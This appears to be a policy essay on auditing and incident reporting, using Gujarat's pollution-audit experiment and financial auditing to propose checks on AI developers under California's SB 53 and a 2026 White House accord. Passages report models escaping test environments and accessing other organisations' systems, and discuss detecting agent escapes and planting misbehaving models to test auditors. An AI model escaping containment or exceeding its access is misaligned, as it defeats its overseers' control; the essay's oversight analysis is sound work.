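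California could try this with what it already collects. The Office of Emergency Services accepts incident reports from the public as well as from developers, and the attorney general receives reports from employees. But the office must review only the developers' reports, and can choose whether to review the public's. Outsiders cannot do the calculation themselves, because they cannot match an anonymous total with a list of news stories. Both lists must also define an incident in the same way. If journalists count every escape and the state counts only escapes that injure someone, the gap between the lists reflects the law's scope, not concealment. Massachusetts avoided this problem when it compared amputations in compensation claims with reports to OSHA, because an amputation is easy to recognise in both.

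### When companies report everything

Regulators can also receive too many reports. American banks must report transactions that look like money laundering, and the government can fine them for missing one. The economist Előd Takáts modelled the result in 2011 in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. His argument works as follows in simplified form. A bank thinks there is a probability x that a transaction is criminal. Filing a report costs c. If the bank stays silent about a real crime, the government finds out with probability p and fines it F. The bank files when

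x × p × F > c

With c at $100, p at 10% and F at $1 million, the bank reports anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.01%. Heavier fines therefore lead to more reports, each less informative to the government.

Excessive reporting can leave investigators worse off. Suppose they have time to examine 1,000 reports. If banks file 1,000, of which 200 describe actual money laundering, the investigators find all 200. If frightened banks file 50,000 reports that look alike, and 400 describe actual laundering, a random 1,000 will contain about eight of those. Takáts found that American data fitted his model, since reports and fines had risen while money-laundering prosecutions had fallen. He proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal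 2023, or more than 12,000 a day.

AI reporting is a long way from this. SB 53 punishes only missed reports, but its definition of an incident is so narrow that hardly anything qualifies. A much broader definition could produce too many reports, though, because one company can run an enormous number of agents. If a developer ran a million agent tasks a day and had to report each one in which an agent exceeded its permissions, a rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 reports a day. Arnold and Llerena sensibly suggest that developers report the most severe events quickly and cover the rest in periodic, aggregated reports.

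### Protecting those who report

A company also compares the cost of reporting an incident with the risk of getting caught hiding it. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $5 million in lawsuits and penalties if it became known, and the fine for hiding it is $1 million. Reporting costs $5 million. If the chance of discovery is 20%, hiding costs an average of 0.2 × $6 million = $1.2 million. For reporting to be cheaper, the state would have to discover more than 83% of hidden incidents or, if the chance of discovery stayed at 20%, protect companies that report from more than $3.8 million of the cost.

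Aviation uses the second approach. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes the names. The Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, will generally not fine a pilot or suspend a licence over an accidental violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations do not qualify. The system works partly because NASA has no power to punish anyone, and because a report that takes a few minutes can protect a pilot from a penalty. However, regulators give up some penalties, and voluntary reports can show what kinds of mistake occur but not how often.

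AI reporting rules have only part of this protection. The Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but a company could still be fined for a breach its report reveals. SB 53 keeps reports confidential but does not stop the attorney general from using them against the company. Other developers will have noticed that OpenAI published an account of the July break-in and that California sued it four months later. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, however, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. A fair rule might protect companies from state penalties for accidental incidents they report on time and keep heavy fines for concealment. California would still need a way to catch companies that conceal incidents.

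Employees are one such means, and SB 53 strongly protects some of them. A developer may not retaliate, and if an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal or demotion, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Employees who win can recover their legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

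*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. Legislators removed contractors, and the act's main protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees faked logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of the law. But if the event falls below SB 53's threshold for an incident, the company's silence about it is probably not a violation. Even a safety employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company broke SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The narrow definition of an incident therefore also limits what employees can safely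 report.

Industry groups objected that existing law already protected whistleblowers and that terms such as "specific and substantial danger" were subjective. They have a point about the wording, because an employee deciding whether to risk a career would also want to know exactly what those terms cover.

Outsiders find problems too, as the wiki showed, but many do not know where to report them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously, and the forms had between seven and 53 fields. Its alternative is a single form that can send one standard report to several developers and databases at once. Consultations with 49 experts showed a familiar conflict between people who report flaws, who want a short form, and people who receive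 the reports, who want detail.

A shared format would also make it much easier to match incidents between lists. However, a report sent to two databases at once appears in both because of a single discovery. Such reports would increase the overlap, and the two-list formula would then make the official record look more complete than it is. To avoid this, the databases would have to record who first reported each incident and leave out the shared copies when they compare lists.

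## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

A regulator with too few inspectors can require companies to hire an outside auditor to check their claims. New York City did this for hiring software, and the Illinois AI bill would do it for the largest developers. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a customer. Four economists tested how much this matters in Gujarat, India, by comparing auditors' reports with independent measurements at the same factories.

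### An audit for less than the cost of the measurements

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to undergo yearly audits, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the economists' work. Auditors had to visit each plant in three seasons, measure its air and water pollution, and send the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

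The safeguards were strict on paper. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity.

Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The board assumed the reports were unreliable and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did not follow up on them, and lost.

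### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The economists randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
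2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report contained. This covered the average cost of an audit and left a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, which means that they independently measured the same pollutants at the same places. Their staff arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
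4. In the second year only, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

For each pollutant, the accuracy score was

score = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants, so dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. If an auditor reported 140, the back-check found 240 and the standard deviation was 100, the score would be −1. A reading that matched the back-check exactly scored zero, and an auditor's overall score was the average of these scores.

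Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without warning the plants' auditors. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants from both groups.

### The same auditors, different numbers

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from their boiler chimneys, but back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit, while back-checks found only 19% in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their audits suggested, probably because an auditor who skips the measurement cannot know that a plant is clean, and a figure just under the limit attracts little attention.

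The table covers all the air and water pollutants in the comparison.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. The bottom row is the difference between the two rows above it, so it would understate the errors if some auditors reported violations that did not exist. Some false reporting continued under the new system, as auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

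Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

The new system had no significant effect on whether plants filed audits. Between 64% and 74% of the plants in each group filed one each year. Some of the plants that did not file had closed or believed that the rule did not cover them, and some apparently preferred to risk a penalty.

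### Who cleaned up

Plants under the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the ordinary plants. For one measure of organic waste in water, which had a standard deviation of 203 milligrams per litre, that difference would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30.

Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest fifth of the readings. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance. This matches how the board punished violations. A plant that exceeded the limit by less than half received a closure warning or lost its electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for a plant at more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore mattered most to the worst polluters.

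The size of the reduction in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few ordinary plants had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings cut the estimated effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argued against capping because those plants had long records of violations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants. In the 2013 paper, however, the reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

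The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They counted only part of what plants spent on cleaning up, so the net benefit is probably smaller than these figures imply.

### Which change did the work?

The experiment tested all the changes together because there were too few plants to test each change separately. Some of the changes would probably have failed on their own. If nobody checks an auditor's work, a higher fee only increases the profit from inventing a report. An auditor chosen at random but paid less than the measurements cost would also have a reason to skip them.

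The timing of the accuracy pay provides the best evidence on a single component. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported for plants under the new system gradually fell, perhaps because the plants were cleaning up. When accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, reported pollution for these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports for the ordinary plants stayed flat. Factories are unlikely to have suddenly become dirtier in January, so the bonus probably made auditors more honest. But the number of audit firms in the new system also rose that year, from 18 to 27, so a change of auditors could explain some of the jump.

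The bonus was too small to make honesty the more profitable choice. Duflo and colleagues estimated that visiting a plant, taking samples and testing them cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees.

| Pay rule | Invent the readings | Measure properly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat fee | 45,000 | 45,000 − 26,000 = 19,000 |
| Accuracy pay | 35,000 | 52,500 − 26,000 = 26,500 |

Even with accuracy pay, auditors still made 8,500 rupees more by inventing readings than by taking them, down from 26,000, and that doesn't count any bribe from the plant. They must have cared about something besides the money, and most likely they feared that the board would withdraw their certificates or give them no more plants.

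Back-checks make that fear realistic at a modest cost, because each auditor writes many reports. If an auditor has ten plants and each has a 20% chance of a back-check, the auditor has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every check. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative evidence that back-checks had an effect of their own. Audit firms reported more accurately on ordinary plants if the colleges had recently back-checked one of their clients.

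### Why extra inspections achieved less

During the same years, the economists ran a second experiment in which the board doubled inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that these plants complied only slightly more often.

The economists' explanation is that the extra inspections were badly targeted. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they concentrated on the ones they suspected. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while the plants that looked dirtiest might receive ten. Random visits found fewer extreme violators, which were the plants the board punished. In the economists' simulation, inspecting a plant the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as inspecting a random one, though this ratio is less certain than the experimental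 result.

Assigning auditors at random was therefore useful because it stopped plants from shopping for a lenient one, but randomly choosing which plants to inspect was wasteful because it ignored what inspectors already knew. The economists also found that the board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits are one way to supply that information.

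### What Gujarat kept

In 2012 the board's leaders approved random assignment of auditors, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors, but not pay for accuracy. The High Court had created the audits, so it had to approve any change, and the reform began only on 23 January 2015, according to 3ie. Since that spring, software has assigned auditors at random, so neither the board nor the plants can choose them. Plants pay a fixed fee.

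The board dropped the most important safeguard, on-site back-checks. As of 2019, officials only reviewed the reports at their desks. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspected that the obstacles were money, staff shortages and the influence of existing auditors. The economists' reasoning suggests that the remaining reform is much weaker than the one they tested, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no risk of a second measurement can invent the readings and keep the money that real measurements would have cost.

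Nobody has repeated the experiment's measurements since, but the available evidence is discouraging. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, examined 26 environmental audits from 2017 to 2019. Only six included the total quantity of pollution a plant emitted, and five of those had calculated it incorrectly. The state government answered that its limits apply to concentrations. That is a fair defence of the omission, but it does little to explain why the auditors' air samples did not match the board's own inspections or the continuous monitors on some chimneys. Some mismatch is normal because pollution varies from day to day. These were also mostly large plants, such as power stations and refineries, while the experiment had covered small and medium-sized ones.

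The board's capacity to check anything had also shrunk. It collected about 2.1 samples for every industrial permit in 2007–08 and 0.8 in 2019–20.

Pollution regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the Gujarat model but did not adopt it. In August 2025 India's environment ministry issued national rules that create a certified profession of environmental auditors. Govindarajan's *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* lists random allocation among their features. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the ministry has left payment to later guidelines. The rules bar auditors with financial ties to the companies they audit. Gujarat's old system also had rules against conflicts of interest, but they did not work because the audit fee itself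 created a conflict.

### Inspecting the accountants

In American financial auditing, a public body inspects auditors, but companies still choose and pay them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit publicly traded companies. Three former heads of the SEC had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

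Companies came under the new regime at different times, depending on when their financial year ended, who audited them and when inspections of their auditor began. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett used these differences to compare companies before and after the change. They found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news once a company's auditor came under public oversight. To take made-up numbers, if a given surprise in profits used to move a share price by 2% and now moves it by 3%, investors presumably trust the figure more. The result measures investors' trust, which can be mistaken, though they lose money when they rely on bad figures.

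Some foreign governments do not let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better audits than those it could not. Governments that block these inspections may also supervise their own auditors less strictly, which could explain part of the difference.

DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, examined audits of the systems companies use to prevent accounting errors. After inspectors criticised more of these audits, the auditors gave more clients a failing opinion. But DeFond and Lennox acknowledged that earlier research had generally found little evidence that inspections improve American audits, and that the accounting profession considered them largely ineffective. On balance the evidence favours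 inspection, but it is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because none of these researchers could measure a company's true accounts the way back-checkers there measured smoke.

Credit ratings provide some evidence on whether it matters who pays. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

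### Auditors for AI developers

In Illinois, AI developers would hire their own auditors, much as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment, and so will the companies that signed the 2026 White House commitments. A government could change this fairly easily by collecting a fixed fee from each developer, then choosing and paying the auditor itself.

Random assignment requires several auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they wanted more work than the new system could offer. Far fewer organisations can judge whether a frontier model could help build a weapon or escape its developer's control. If there were only three, each would expect to audit the same companies again, and some of their staff might hope to work for those companies. Random assignment would still be worthwhile, because a developer could no longer dismiss an auditor for an unfavourable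 report.

Assignments for AI audits should probably also last longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest this for complex fields such as finance, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. The drawback is that auditors grow more familiar with their clients. Duflo and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues, who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

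Giving auditors access is a harder problem. An auditor in Gujarat needed a sample from a chimney or a drain. An AI auditor may need a model with its safeguards switched off, internal logs and hours of staff time, all of which the developer controls. Choosing the auditor at random achieves little if the developer can give an auditor it doesn't want an older model and slow answers. The law would have to specify what access auditors get and guarantee the same access to whoever does the back-check.

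Unannounced checks are also difficult with AI models. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day, which is one reason the back-checks were unannounced. A back-checker can test a public AI model without warning through an ordinary customer account, but nobody outside the company can do that with an internal model.

Back-checks also need a figure that can be measured twice, such as a bias audit's impact ratios or, if both testers use the same settings, the score on a published test. A regulator with many such scores could look for bunching just inside a limit, as in Gujarat. A single score, like the xAI model's 49% on a test of lying against a company limit of 50%, cannot show such a pattern.

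Where an audit rests on judgement and has no such figure, a regulator could still detect bias by checking which auditors tend to be more lenient. Suppose it appointed a second auditor for each of 12 developers, and the developer's own auditor was more lenient in ten or more cases. If each auditor were equally likely to be the more lenient one, that would happen only about 2% of the time. The result would indicate a bias among auditors hired by developers, though it could not show which auditor was right in any single case.

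Another method doesn't need an agreed reading. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), in which an employer tests a monitor by secretly changing something and seeing whether the monitor reports it. They thought back-checks were a good substitute for this in factories. The test may be easier to run directly in AI, since a regulator could have a model trained to misbehave in a known way, or plant fake entries in a set of logs. It could then pay auditors according to how many of the planted problems they found. Auditors would have to mistake the test for a real assignment, which is hard to arrange when there are so few real assignments. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than unknown ones, so a good score would be a better sign of diligence than of skill.

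## Which checks make empty documents costly?

An independent auditor still has to decide what to check. Confirming that a document exists raises p, the chance that somebody notices a missing one, but not q, the chance that somebody notices false or empty content. OSHA's current programme, as Gilmore and Jillings describe it, checks only for missing summaries. Other checks can raise q, and some of them require very few resources.

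### Checking a random sample of claims

A company that cannot predict which of its statements will be tested has to get all of them right. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, where false reports became much rarer when only a fifth of auditors' readings were back-checked, although the way auditors were paid and assigned had also changed.

Sampling is cheap because a few checks go a long way. If a share s of a document's claims is false and an auditor tests n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is

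1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With 10% of claims false and 22 checks, that is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%.

| Share of claims that are false | Checks needed for a 90% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 11 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |

Document length hardly matters, so 22 checks work about as well on a system card with 2,000 claims as on one with 200.

A random sample can miss the most important false claim. Suppose a system card makes 200 factual claims, and the only false one is that the model cannot help anyone build a weapon. A random sample of 22 claims would include it just 11% of the time. An auditor should therefore test every claim that the release decision depended on and sample the rest. Finding no errors in a sample is also weak evidence that every claim is true. If six of the 200 claims were false, a sample of 22 would include none of them about half the time.

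If auditors recognise only half of the false claims they test, only 5% of their checks will find one in a document where 10% of the claims are false. They will then need 45 checks instead of 22. Someone has to list the claims before auditors can test them. The auditor should publish how many were too vague to test, because otherwise a company could improve its results by writing more vaguely.

In practice, time limits how many claims evaluators can check. If each claim takes two days to verify, 22 claims take 44 days of work, or about three weeks for a team of three. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days.

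### Reports that look too good

An inspector can also start with the cleanest reports, as OSHA does on a small scale when it lists a few workplaces with unusually low injury rates for inspection. Suppose an industry has 1,000 workplaces. One hundred of them record no injuries, whatever happens, and the other 900 honestly record an average of 4.8 a year. Only about seven of the honest ones will have a year without injuries by chance. A random visit would find a concealer 10% of the time, while a visit to a workplace that reported zero injuries would find one 93% of the time.

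Real workplaces differ more than that. If 300 of the honest ones are much safer and average one injury a year, about 110 of them will truthfully report zero, and the success rate drops to about 46%. That is still more than four times the rate from random visits.

There is good evidence that clean reports deserve suspicion. For example, 195 warehouses and online retailers reported no injuries, and readings from Gujarati plants clustered just under the limit. The evidence that inspecting employers with clean reports improves their record-keeping is weaker, partly because OSHA has put so few of them on its inspection list. Employers could also adapt by reporting two injuries instead of none, so an agency should keep some of its visits random.

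For AI, the obvious candidates for checking are a developer that reports no incidents and a system card in which the model passes every safety test. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems. A rival that runs similar tests and reports nothing may have better containment, or it may not be looking. An auditor could ask how its staff would have noticed an escape and how many of last month's test logs they read.

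### Measuring the same thing twice

A second measurement can catch errors that look plausible on paper. Workers' compensation claims and air monitors at factory fences both revealed large gaps in what companies had reported. The method works only for facts that two people can measure in the same way, so it can't check much of a safety framework.

Published test scores are the easiest AI claims to remeasure, since a back-checker can rerun many of the tests through an ordinary customer account. But the back-checker may not be testing the same model. Brundage and colleagues mention developers that update a model during an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are busy.

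Chance also produces differences. On a 1,000-question test, two honest measurements of a model that gets half the questions right can easily differ by four percentage points. If a developer reports 49% against its own limit of 50% and the back-check gives 52%, the auditor has learned little, but a back-check of 60% would need an explanation.

### Testing whether a practice runs

When a promise is about what a system does automatically, software can test the system and record what happens, as in the crawl that sent opt-out signals to thousands of websites. But a site could pass that test and still track the user, so these tests need to measure something as close as possible to the harm.

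This approach suits OpenAI's statement that its models run with restricted outside connections by default. A small program inside the test environment could try to reach an outside address every hour and send the results to the auditor. It would miss any route it did not try, and an escaping agent might find one. But it would detect a switched-off control within an hour, while a yearly audit might never detect it.

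Auditors could test some duties by telephone or email. According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 requires developers to give the public a way to contact them and to update anonymous reporters every month. An auditor could send ten test messages and count the replies, much as New York State auditors tested New York City's complaint hotline.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when one of them changes. A finding that a filter blocks dangerous requests would lapse when the developer replaces the filter. Without such a rule, a company could keep citing an old audit after the product has changed.

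### Fixed fields and a public list of absentees

A form that requires a number is harder to fill with boilerplate. The company has to give a real figure, invent one or leave a visible blank. Fixed answers are also easy to compare, which is how auditors caught contradictions in factories' pollution reports. But a badly designed field can be nearly useless, like the highest size range for training text on the EU's form, or misleading, like some answers on American banks' privacy forms.

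SB 53 is most precise about the information that matters least. The transparency report must give the model's release date, languages and types of output, which developers advertise anyway. For the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators, the law requires only "summaries". California could require a few specifics in those summaries, such as how many days outside evaluators had, whether they could test the model without its safeguards, and how many of their recommendations the developer rejected.

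Publishing the names of organisations that failed to file costs very little, raises p, and lets customers and journalists add to the penalty. There is little evidence that it works, though, since OpenAI probably published its late EU summaries more because the enforcement date was approaching than because it was embarrassed.

Identifying who failed to publish a document also requires a list of everyone who owes one. Whether SB 53 covers a developer depends on how much computing power it used, which outsiders can only estimate. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and it has to consider whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered. If they could, the state could publish a table of covered developers with the date of each document, and nobody would have to guess whether a developer without a document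 was exempt or had failed to publish. A table like this would add little for the most famous companies, but it would help far more with New York's hiring audits, where employers decide privately whether the law applies.

### A sentence an auditor can test

None of these checks works on a sentence that cannot be false. Brundage and colleagues write that outside evaluators mostly measure models and seldom verify companies' claims, partly because companies have not made claims specific enough to verify. An invented but typical framework sentence might read:

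> We apply appropriate safeguards before releasing models with advanced cyber capabilities.

A version that an auditor could test, also invented, might read:

> From 1 March 2027, we classify a model as high-risk if it solves at least 10 of the 50 tasks in our published hacking test, with 20 attempts at each. We will not release a high-risk model until an outside team has sent it 1,000 requests for help with attacks and it has helped with fewer than 10. Our head of security signs the result, and we publish it on the day of release.

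| Part | What the new sentence commits to | How an auditor would check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 10 of 50 tasks; fewer than 10 of 1,000 requests | Count the results in the original logs |
| Test | A published hacking test, then requests from an outside team | Rerun a sample of both |
| Date | In force from 1 March 2027; result published on release day | Compare the dates of the test, the signature and the release |
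| Responsible person | The head of security | Interview that person and ask what they read before signing |

The new sentence is longer, but it makes a commitment that the company can break. The company could still game it, for example by choosing weak requests or setting a threshold that no model will reach soon. Brundage and colleagues think that frameworks often set the level of unacceptable risk very high, and they want auditors to choose some of the measures instead of only confirming the company's choices. Numbers also go out of date quickly in this field, so a company should be free to replace the hacking test when it becomes too easy, as long as it publishes the replacement before relying on it.

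### What a million dollars can deter

SB 53's penalty clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies when a large developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework.

In the three-choice model, boilerplate costs a firm less than an honest document when the expected fine, qG, is smaller than the extra cost of the honest document, a − b. SB 53 allows a fine of at most $1 million for one violation. Even if the state caught every breach and imposed that maximum, boilerplate would still be cheaper whenever an honest document cost over $1 million more. Five specialists at $400,000 each would cost $2 million a year, and delaying a release could cost far more.

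The clause does not specify how to count violations, and the result depends heavily on the method. The table assumes a year-long breach, a company that releases three models that year, and a court that always imposes the maximum penalty.

| One violation for each | Maximum fine | Breaking the law is cheaper if honesty costs more than this, with certain detection | The same, with a 10% chance of detection |
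| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document | $1 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Model | $3 million | $3 million | $300,000 |
| Day | $365 million | $365 million | $36.5 million |

A court could also count each false statement as a separate violation. If 20 of a system card's 200 claims were false, an auditor who checked 22 would expect to find about two, so the company would face at most about $2 million in penalties.

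New York City's hiring law counts each day of unlawful use as a separate violation, and SB 53 has no such provision. A developer would probably argue that publishing a bad document is a single event, much as the construction company Volks successfully argued about unrecorded injuries. The $10 million cap in an earlier version of the bill would have made every figure in the table ten times larger, but whether violations are counted by the day matters far more.

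The value of q is just as uncertain. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill once required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns.

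Daily counting would give companies good reason to promise as little as possible. The law excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but its penalty clause contains no similar excuse for failing to follow a framework, so a company could face $1 million a day for a commitment it overlooked. The state could start the daily count only when it notifies the company of a problem. That would protect companies that make honest mistakes, but a company could then wait for the notice before doing the work.

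### The first plans for auditing AI developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, so that readers can tell how much to trust an auditor's approval. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. They recommend this level for frontier developers generally. For the leading developers, they recommend the second level as a near-term goal, with more access for auditors and less reliance on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues did not think the top two levels were feasible yet in January 2026.

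They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB in financial auditing, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They are more cautious about who should pay. They warn that auditors who compete for the audited company's business may end up "rubber stamping". They suggest money from insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator, but recommend none of these because there is so little evidence on which works. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the idea, though not obviously in the restrictions on who pays.

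The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem. By one estimate, only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20.

In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues advised California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The field is small. One person who worked on the report has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI.

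The federal government has moved faster, though without a law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which runs to two pages including the signatures. As Mascellino summarises it, each company training and deploying frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
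- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes problems

In December the companies agreed on a deadline of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal team, hiring the auditor and announcing a plan for the controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum standards for the controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committee meet by then.

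The company chooses the auditor. The White House statement, quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies to "hire an external auditor". The published summaries mention no approved list of auditors, limit on how long an auditor may serve, guaranteed access or duty to publish the findings. This arrangement is close to Gujarat's system before the experiment, but without a regulator to receive the reports.

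The order of the deadlines weakens the audit requirement further. A company that meets each deadline on the last day will hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply and a month before the board committee meets. Managers would then probably choose the auditor who later reports on them. Stan notes that the audits have no completion deadline.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. Wheeler (2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*) objects that it leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under the three-choice model, F and G are both zero for a company that ignores the accord, apart from the embarrassment. With only six signatories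 and a public deadline, p is close to one, so all six will probably announce an auditor. How much each auditor does will depend on its contract with the company.

Some small improvements would not need a new law. The board committee could choose the auditor and set the fee before the work begins. The companies could also publish the auditor's name, the days worked and any access requests they refused.

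### Objections to more auditing

Audits create more paperwork, because staff write memos for the auditor, who then ends up examining those memos. Brundage and colleagues want strict quality standards so that auditing does not become a "checkbox exercise". This problem is worst in audits of procedures and smaller in the checks described here, since rerunning a test or trying a blocked connection needs little new writing. Auditors could also give most weight to records the company made for its own use, such as logs and messages about a launch. They should give very little weight to a policy document dated a week before the audit.

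Fixed fields can also make people stop thinking. A form covers only the risks its designers foresaw, and staff who have filled in every box may feel they have finished. That is a good reason to include an open question, such as which risk not covered elsewhere on the form worries the safety team most, and to let auditors widen their inquiry when they find something odd. But replacing the form with free text would not make anyone think harder, and would mainly make it more difficult to see who had not thought about the risks.

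Audits do put secrets at risk, because a few auditors who had seen inside every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies. Companies already manage similar risks when they open their systems and accounts to security testers and possible buyers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises. METR tried something similar when it read an unredacted safety document and then stated publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted originals for five years, but it gives outside auditors no right to see them.

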